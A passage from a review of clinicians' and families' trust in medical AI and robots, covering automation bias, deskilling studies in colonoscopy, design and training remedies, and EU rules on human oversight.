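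Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of a patient. A statistical test could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. This suggests that physicians did not widely copy the assessments, but a few could have followed bad advice without changing the overall result.

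### Whether clinicians lose skill

Relying on a machine could also make clinicians less accurate without it. If the unaided accuracy of the clinician in the X-ray example fell from 85% to 80%, the machine would be right in 69% of their disagreements instead of 61%. She would then have more reason to defer to it but be worse at catching its mistakes.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the live video. Sánchez describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

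This result is cause for concern, but it does not establish that AI causes a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, so other changes over those months could explain the fall. The patients examined without the software may also have differed. For example, if endoscopists tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, the other patients would have had fewer to find.

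A later Norwegian trial found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
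|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed reliably better or worse after losing the software than before first using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because those endoscopists were still using the software in other procedures. They may have got used to waiting for it to mark a polyp, and that habit could fade once the software was gone.

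However, the Norwegian trial does not rule out some decline. Its margin of error for experienced endoscopists includes a fall of about five percentage points, and the inexperienced group was gaining practice over the same period, which could have hidden a decline. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, although much of the benefit from this kind of software comes from finding small growths.

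The experienced group is a weak test for another reason. The software did not help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have resisted using it effectively. Endoscopists who ignore the software's marks are unlikely to become dependent on them. Those who rely on it heavily are the most likely to lose skill, so a stronger study would measure how closely each endoscopist followed it.

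A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that clinicians' detection without the software held steady after it was introduced. But over three years, ordinary learning could have offset a loss of skill.

### Robots in surgery and rehabilitation

The studies of screen-based advice apply only indirectly to surgical robots. In most robot-assisted operations today, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console. The robot carries out her movements and gives no advice, so she has nothing to weigh against her own judgement. She could still overtrust it, for example by assuming that it will stop her from cutting too deeply when it has no such safeguard. The physical therapist's worry about a robot that carries out a "dumb" instruction applies here too.

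If a surgical robot performs a step by itself, the surgeon becomes a supervisor who has to notice a problem and take over in time. She is then more like the drivers in Waytz and colleagues' simulator than a radiologist reading a scan. Helmi and colleagues note that systems that leave the clinician more control may be easier to trust, but they also require training and more of her attention.

Rehabilitation robots leave more room for disagreement. The Lokomat, for example, supports a child walking on a treadmill, and a therapist may want to stop the session while the robot's program is still running. If she does nothing, the robot carries on, whereas a radiologist has to act to accept the software's suggestion. Hesitating therefore has the same effect as deferring to the robot, which could make over-reliance more common than with software on a screen. But the therapist can see the child's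 face and feel a muscle tighten, so she may have better evidence that something is wrong.

Some clinicians in the interviews distinguished between a robot's functions. One occupational therapist worried more about how the robot would drive than about how it would reward a child. A physical therapist was willing to trust a fully automatic robot if it could detect obstacles. Both judgements are sensible because they depend on what the robot can do.

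All 11 clinicians said they would feel more comfortable using a robot if a parent were in the room. A parent could help by recognising distress that the therapist misses. But the parent's presence could also weaken supervision if the therapist expects the parent to speak up while the parent assumes the therapist would have stopped anything dangerous.

### Human-likeness, still untested with clinicians

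A limited search found no experiment that varied the human-likeness of a clinical robot or adviser and measured how clinicians responded. The closest studies involve patients or the general public. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a rapid review, found four articles on anthropomorphism, all reporting that human-like traits raise patients' trust in systems such as surgical robots and chatbots. *Who is more trustworthy?* (2026) varied how human-like an AI triage doctor seemed, but its 210 participants judged the AI doctor as users rather than as clinicians.

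A clinician may respond differently from a patient to a robot's advice, because she can compare it with her own assessment. She also works with people all day and might readily treat a talking robot as a colleague, but neither possibility is evidence that she will overtrust it.

According to Sánchez, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If even a human label makes little difference, a face on a robot might not make much either. But the experiment tested the effect of a label rather than a face or a voice, and it did not involve a robot.

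Language models complicate the division between human-like and plain machines. They have no body, but they write in fluent, confident sentences, which could make a weak diagnosis sound well considered. Sánchez calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. To test it, researchers could give physicians the same wrong diagnosis either in a conversational explanation or as a bare entry in the patient's record. They could also have a humanoid robot and a tablet give therapists the same advice to continue an exercise that is hurting the patient, and compare how often the therapists followed each.

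### Blame for following and for refusing

A clinician may also follow or reject a machine's recommendation because of how others will judge her. Sánchez explains that medical negligence law compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, which is still unsettled for AI. A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if she rejects a correct one.

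Fear of blame can lead the clinician either to follow the machine or to reject it, even if she knows exactly how reliable it is. Suppose she considers only the blame she would face for a mistake. If she expects equal blame for wrongly following the machine and for wrongly rejecting it, she should follow it whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the original example the chance is 61%, so she follows it.

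If a clinician expects twice as much blame for following a wrong machine as for overruling a right one, she will follow it only when the chance that it is right is above 67%. Below that, she keeps her own answer even when the machine is more likely to be right, which is defensive rejection. If she instead expects twice as much blame for overruling a machine that turns out to be right, 33% is enough, and she will follow even a machine that is right in only 35% of disagreements.

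In the last case, the clinician has judged the machine's ability correctly but follows it to protect herself, even though it is probably wrong. An observer might mistake this for overtrust. As with the hopeful parents, researchers could tell the difference by asking her to estimate how reliable the machine is.

A clinician can be right to consider the consequences of a mistake when making a decision. If missing a cancer would be far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, she should take a machine's warning seriously even when it is probably wrong. The problem arises when the choice that is safer for her is less safe for the patient.

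Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, and that the regulator for British doctors has received complaints about doctors misusing AI. These reports do not show whether doctors have become more deferential or more resistant to AI as a result.

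Clinicians can reject a machine because of its mistakes as well as from fear of blame. According to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), some endoscopists become reluctant to act on AI after seeing it make errors or raise too many false alarms, while others may defer to it even when their own judgement is more accurate.

Clinicians can often avoid choosing immediately by ordering another test or asking a colleague. This makes sense when the machine has a 61% chance of being right, because a good test could show whether it is. But a doctor who fears blame may also order tests that are unlikely to change the treatment, which costs money and can expose patients to further risks. Sánchez considers it plausible that AI will increase such defensive testing, but no study has yet measured whether it does.

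## Design, training and rules that keep trust in line with ability

Designers can try to prevent overtrust by changing how a robot looks, what it tells people about its limits, how it asks for a decision, or what experience users get with it before they use it alone. Any of these can reduce trust too much. If a warning makes a therapist ignore a robot's good advice as often as its bad advice, it lowers her trust without making it better calibrated. A remedy works if people follow fewer of the robot's wrong recommendations and about as many of its right ones. Few of the experiments described here measured both.

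### Looks that fit the job

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers match a robot's appearance and manner to its role and ability instead of making it as appealing as possible. If people assume that a robot with eyes can see and one with hands can grip, leaving off misleading eyes or hands gives them less reason to overestimate it. The paper cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says a robot violates its "appearance promise" when its body implies abilities it lacks.

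Some critics object to the way companies sell home robots. Expressive faces, plush surfaces and selected demonstration videos build trust before a buyer has seen the robot do anything in person. Aroyo and colleagues argue that designers should also counteract anthropomorphism they did not intend, because people are well known to see human qualities in machines.

The evidence that plainer robots reduce over-reliance is weak. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people deferred to a text box almost as often as to a humanoid, so removing the humanoid's body would have prevented few of their errors. A plain design could matter more where people have to guess what a robot can do, as a buyer does in a shop, but no experiment described here tests that.

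Removing human-like features also has a drawback, which is greatest in therapy. Borenstein and colleagues describe KASPAR, a robot the size of a young child, whose designers gave it facial expressions and gestures to encourage children with autism to interact with other people. It could not do this without a face, whereas an exoskeleton can support a child's legs equally well without one. This fits the meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which human-like design helped consistently with social robots but not with other kinds.

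The case is less clear in teaching. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Gaudiello and colleagues in which people tended to change their answers to match a robot's suggestions. They note that this could be useful when a robot tutors a child. But the same tendency would lead the child to accept the robot's mistakes.

One possible compromise is to keep a robot's friendly manner and separately correct what users believe it can do. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish between what users think a robot can do and how comfortable they feel with it, but warn that the same features affect both. In a caregiving study they cite, one short session with a soft gripper raised people's trust in robots, although a soft surface does not guarantee that a robot will press gently. Designers who keep a therapy robot's face therefore need other safeguards.

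### Promising less

A company can also lower expectations without changing the robot, for example by describing it as a beginner. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Paepcke and Takayama in which people with low expectations were less disappointed and thought better of the robot than people with high ones. This finding is useful to a manufacturer, but it does not show that people relied on the robot more carefully.

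The pet-feeder study by Ullrich and colleagues is a better test because it recorded what people did. A poor demonstration lowered their trust but did not reliably make them check more often, and most of the drop in trust was gone after a week of successful feeding. Low expectations may protect people in the first few days, when they know least about the robot, and then fade unless something renews them.

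Low expectations can also last too long. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that people who expect little of a robot use it less, so they never learn that it can do more. The researchers consider this less serious than overestimation, which can end in an unexpected collision. But which is worse depends on the task, since a patient who refuses a good rehabilitation robot may miss the chance to regain movement.

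### Telling people about the robot's limits

A general warning seems to do little by itself. The students in Skitka's study still followed most of their aid's wrong directives after the experimenters had told them it could fail. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped somewhat.

Explanations can make overtrust worse. The transparent health robot made mothers more inclined to agree with it but hardly improved their ability to check its reasoning. More people followed Nayyar and colleagues' evacuation robot when it falsely claimed to know the closest exit. The explanation from Wang and colleagues' medicine robot, however, did not reliably change people's decisions.

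People do better when the information helps them tell good advice from bad. The informative tone in Carter and colleagues' ship-identification system did this, as did the reliability ratings that physicians saw in the trial of behavioural nudges. The tone relied on the researchers knowing which answers were wrong, an advantage no real robot has.

A robot that flags recommendations as uncertain could give the same kind of help if its flags were accurate. Suppose a robot gives a therapist 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and flags 30 as uncertain. She follows the other 70 and decides the flagged ones herself, with 70% accuracy. In the middle row of the table, the flagged recommendations include 15 of the robot's 20 errors. In the bottom row, the robot flags recommendations at random, so they include only six.

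| Robot's doubts | Errors among the advice she follows | Her correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None; she follows everything | 20 | 80 |
| Accurate | 5 | 86 |
| Random | 14 | 77 |

If the robot marks cases as doubtful at random, she does worse than if it marked none. She spends effort on 30 cases and loses some of the robot's good advice, while most of its errors remain among the recommendations it marked as confident. If the doubts made her distrust the robot completely and she decided every case herself, she would get only 70 right. A confidence display that doesn't match the robot's accuracy can therefore make her decisions worse. Pagliarani and colleagues add that the way a robot presents its confidence also changes how people use it, so engineers have to test the display with users as well as check that the confidence levels are accurate.

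A robot can show some limits through movement. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research by Kwon, Huang and Dragan on motion that expresses what a robot cannot do. For example, a robot might visibly strain at a heavy box before stopping, so that an onlooker can see what it was trying to do and why it stopped. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues on showing people the situations in which a robot's control program is likely to fail. This takes less time than watching the robot all day, but engineers have to know which situations those are.

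Movement that reveals a robot's goal can be harder to predict. Pagliarani and colleagues separate legible motion, which reveals the goal early, from predictable motion, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. A robot arm that swings wide to show that it is reaching for the left cup is more legible, but the detour makes it less predictable, and someone standing on the left may step into its way.

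### Asking for the person's own answer first

If a clinician records her own answer before seeing the machine's, she has to examine the patient or the image, and any disagreement becomes visible. This should help most when the software misses something. A radiologist who has already marked a suspicious spot will notice that the software didn't mark it, whereas one who starts from the software's marks may never look there.

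Answering first does not stop people from deferring to the robot afterwards. Everyone in the drone experiment answered first, and many still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. No group heard the robot's opinion first, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first reduced deference. A clinician who can look at the scan again also has better reason to keep her answer than the participants, who had only glimpsed each picture.

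Asking for the person's answer before showing the machine's also takes time, and it can cause undertrust if she then clings to her answer out of pride. As the disagreement calculation for clinicians showed, the better choice between two conflicting answers depends on how accurate each party is on that kind of case. The most useful screen would therefore ask for the clinician's answer, then show the machine's answer and the machine's record on similar patients.

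People supervising a rehabilitation robot usually have to decide whether to stop a session already under way. Before a child's session, a therapist or parent could say which signs of distress should end it. If the child then shows one of them, the adult can compare that earlier judgement with the robot's program. Nobody seems to have tested this with parents.

### Buttons, alarms and refusals

Borenstein and colleagues suggest several ways to interrupt a user who has stopped paying attention. An exoskeleton could require someone to press a button after a certain time, work only when the main caregiver is nearby, or wait for the caregiver's permission before a task. They did not test these measures.

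The button is the easiest to build but also the easiest to defeat. If an exoskeleton required a press every five minutes, a parent whose child wore it for two hours a day would press the button 24 times daily, or 720 times in a 30-day month. Nearly all of these presses would come when nothing was wrong, so the parent would soon learn to press without looking. A request that appeared only at the foot of a staircase would be harder to ignore, but the device would have to be able to recognise a staircase.

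Requiring the caregiver to be nearby gives stronger protection but takes away some of the freedom families want from the device. In the parent survey, many more respondents wanted their child to use an exoskeleton at school than in a hospital, and a parent can't be at school all day. A teacher could take over the role if the device allowed it, but would need the same training.

Borenstein and colleagues list flashing lights, spoken cues and vibration as possible alarms, and note that the choice depends on the user's physical and mental abilities. In the later survey of 78 clinicians, about 29% preferred a sound and 9% a vibration, while none chose a visual warning. Nine clinicians suggested adapting the warning to the child. Too many alarms can lead to too little trust, as some endoscopists become reluctant to act on AI after repeated false alarms.

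About 36% of those clinicians thought the device should stop working in a risky situation. Whether this is safe depends on timing. Borenstein and colleagues give the example of a child about to climb a ladder in an exoskeleton. Stopping before the climb would frustrate the child, but stopping halfway up would almost certainly injure them. The device could also refuse a task outright. That would protect a child who overestimates it, but it would also override a teenager who understands the risk and wants to try.

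Pagliarani and colleagues describe a more exact way for a robot to decide when to slow down or stop. For physical contact, they define a safety margin as

margin = 1 − (contact force ÷ highest allowable force)

If the limit for a patient's arm is 100 newtons, a contact of 60 newtons leaves a margin of 0.4, while a contact of 120 newtons exceeds the limit and gives a margin of −0.2. The patient may move, so the force can't be predicted exactly. The robot therefore estimates a value that the real margin should fall below in only, say, 5% of trials. It acts only if that value is above zero, and otherwise switches to a safe fallback.

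For example, a quick handover of a cup might leave a typical margin of 0.4 but a low value of −0.1, while a slow one leaves 0.6 and 0.2. The robot should choose the slow handover, even though the quick one would usually be harmless. This protects people whatever they believe about the robot, including someone who has leaned in too close because it looks gentle. However, a robot that is too cautious may halt so often that nobody can work with it. The calculation also covers only the harm that engineers have modelled, so it would not detect a robot coach giving a child the wrong exercise.

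### Letting users see failures before they are alone

Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", a structured first session in which new users experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. They compare this with partly automated cars, whose drivers often discover what the system can't do by watching it fail on the road. A first session would let users discover a robot's limits where someone can step in.

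An instructor has to show a new owner tasks that the robot is likely to get wrong, such as picking up a wet glass, because the owner could easily miss its failures by just watching it work. If the robot fails at 2% of its tasks, an owner who watches ten has only an 18% chance of seeing a failure, and would need to watch about 150 for a 95% chance. The instructor also has to mix in ordinary tasks, because an owner who saw only the hard ones might conclude that the robot was useless.

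Borenstein and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as showing that occasional mistakes by an automated system could keep its users vigilant. They consider whether a healthcare robot should sometimes fail on purpose for this reason. A planned failure seems easy to defend in a first session if everyone knows it may happen, but it is much harder to justify during real treatment because it could injure the patient or make her abandon a useful device.

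They also suggest letting parents choose to receive fewer notices once a robot seems to be working reliably. This would make the device less tiresome, but it would also encourage parents to check less after early success, so later errors could go unnoticed and the benefit could be lost. A safer version would reduce notices only for tested tasks, and restore them after a software update or a change of setting.

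Pagliarani and colleagues also want manufacturers to agree on standard signals for what a robot can and can't do, much as countries standardise traffic signals. At present, each manufacturer invents its own. With a shared standard, a user who had learned on one robot the signal that it can't detect what is behind it would understand the same signal on the next. Rival companies would have to cooperate, however, and familiar signals could lead users to trust an unreliable robot.

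That paper sets out a framework and a research agenda but doesn't test the first session or the standard signals in an experiment. The earlier studies it cites tested separate parts of the approach, such as low expectations and motion that shows inability. They don't show that combining them would reduce over-reliance at home months later.

The paper offers a good way to find out. Researchers would ask users for specific estimates, such as how often the robot will hand over a cup safely, and subtract the measured rate from each estimate. If a user expects 90% and the robot manages 60%, the user overestimates it by 30 points. The paper recommends reporting overestimates and underestimates separately. Otherwise, one user who is 30 points too high and another who is 30 points too low would average out to perfect calibration. Researchers would also record how often people step in or override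 the robot, since beliefs and behaviour can differ.

### Training for families and clinicians who use exoskeletons

Researchers who surveyed parents and clinicians about exoskeletons propose educating parents before their child starts wearing one, especially if use outside clinics becomes common. The training would describe the device's limits, the ways it can fail and the resulting risks. Children, parents and clinicians could also experience or watch failures under controlled conditions. The researchers suggest that manufacturers or the US Food and Drug Administration might require this training.

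Makers of adult exoskeletons already offer certification courses that qualify clinicians to prescribe their devices. The researchers want an equivalent for children's devices that also covers how children will use them and how parents will supervise.

The controlled failures may be the most important part of the training. In the survey, parents whose child had already used an exoskeleton trusted their child in it more than other parents did, so ordinary experience may increase trust without teaching people about the device's limits. A parent who sees the device stop on a practice step, while a therapist holds the child, learns about a limit that a month of use on a flat floor would not show. But this could frighten the child or put off a family who would have benefited from the device. The researchers have not yet tested the training, and they list a framework for studying how evidence of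 limits affects parents' trust as future work.

Borenstein and colleagues also suggest identifying people who are too trusting and giving them extra training. A questionnaire could be a first step, and Beltrão and colleagues recommend measuring trust at different stages of use. However, a questionnaire about trust would miss a parent who reports only moderate trust but mistakenly believes that the exoskeleton is safe on stairs. Asking parents which activities the device can support would reveal that mistake.

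### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its abilities and limits. The company must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

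These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation the European Union adopted that year postponed them and changed the treatment of machines. The table gives the dates for different products.

| Product | Law with the high-risk AI duties | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, such as emotion recognition | AI Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices and toys | AI Act | From 2 August 2028 |
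| High-risk AI in machinery | Machinery Regulation, once amended | By 2 August 2028 |

*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a guide to the changes by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives emotion recognition, medical devices and toys as examples. An exoskeleton sold for therapy would normally be a medical device, so the second row is the row most likely to apply to the families in the surveys. A robot coach that reads a child's expression might come under the first.

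Some products will be exempt from the new duties for a time after those dates. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Union can also limit particular duties, including human oversight, where the law on a type of product already gives equal protection.

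The larger gap is that Article 14 requires suppliers to make awareness possible, which may not prevent overtrust. Skitka's students relied too much on their aid even though they knew it could fail. The passage does not require companies to measure how often users follow wrong advice, and it does not mention faces or voices. It also covers only the people assigned to oversee the system, which would normally include a therapist but probably not a parent sitting in on the session.

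*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the law, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that doubles the number of scans each radiologist reads may increase over-reliance without any change to the software. The analysis also questions how authorities could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias.

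The Act also requires suppliers and organisations that use AI to take measures to support AI literacy among staff and others who operate it on their behalf. The 2026 changes make clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so a clinic could meet the duty with a short course that never shows staff a system failing. The duty probably wouldn't cover a parent using an exoskeleton at home.

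### Machines that explain themselves

Home and industrial robots come mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery* by FEES, the federation of European ergonomics societies. Changes in 2026 exempt machinery from most of the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with risks at work, explains that a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under each law.

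The requirements for high-risk AI move into machinery law. The amendments, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, require the European Commission to add rules reflecting the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. Until the Commission writes these rules, it is unclear whether they will keep the reference to automation bias in the same form.

Those rules will cover AI that is a safety component or is itself the machine. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), functions that only assist users will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no danger to health or safety. An AI system that stops a robot's arm before it hits someone would count as high-risk, but a friendly voice probably would not. The voice can lead a parent to leave the room while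 working as its designers intended, so a test based on failure may miss the harm that overtrust causes.

Under the Machinery Regulation, as reproduced by Certifico, machines that operate with varying autonomy and can change their own behaviour must also, where relevant, respond to people appropriately and tell operators what they are going to do and why. The regulation's examples of suitable responses include words, gestures and facial expressions.

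This should make robots easier to anticipate, so that a user can step aside when a robot is about to turn left. But it also encourages some of the features that lead people to overestimate robots, and the passage includes no recommendation that robots communicate what they can't do. The owner of a robot that clearly announces every movement could still believe, wrongly, that it understands her children.

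### Rules on human-like services and on contact

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. It is unclear whether they apply to robots. Social robots that converse through an online service are the most likely to be covered, while exoskeletons and industrial arms offer no human-like interaction to regulate.

Technical standards deal mainly with physical injury. Pagliarani and colleagues describe industrial standards that limit the force and pressure a robot may apply to different parts of the body, and a newer document on how to measure them. These limits reduce the harm when someone overestimates a robot and comes too close to it.

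Limits written for factories do not transfer easily to care. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot working near a premature baby's head or airway would need evidence specific to that use. In their example of a humanoid that hands water to an elderly patient, designers must also consider pinched fingers, spills and the robot losing its balance. They would set separate limits for patients, visitors and staff, and use the most cautious ones when the robot can't identify the person in front of it. They would also compare the force the patient expects with the force the robot applies. This would check the patient's beliefs about the robot, which a contact limit alone does not do.
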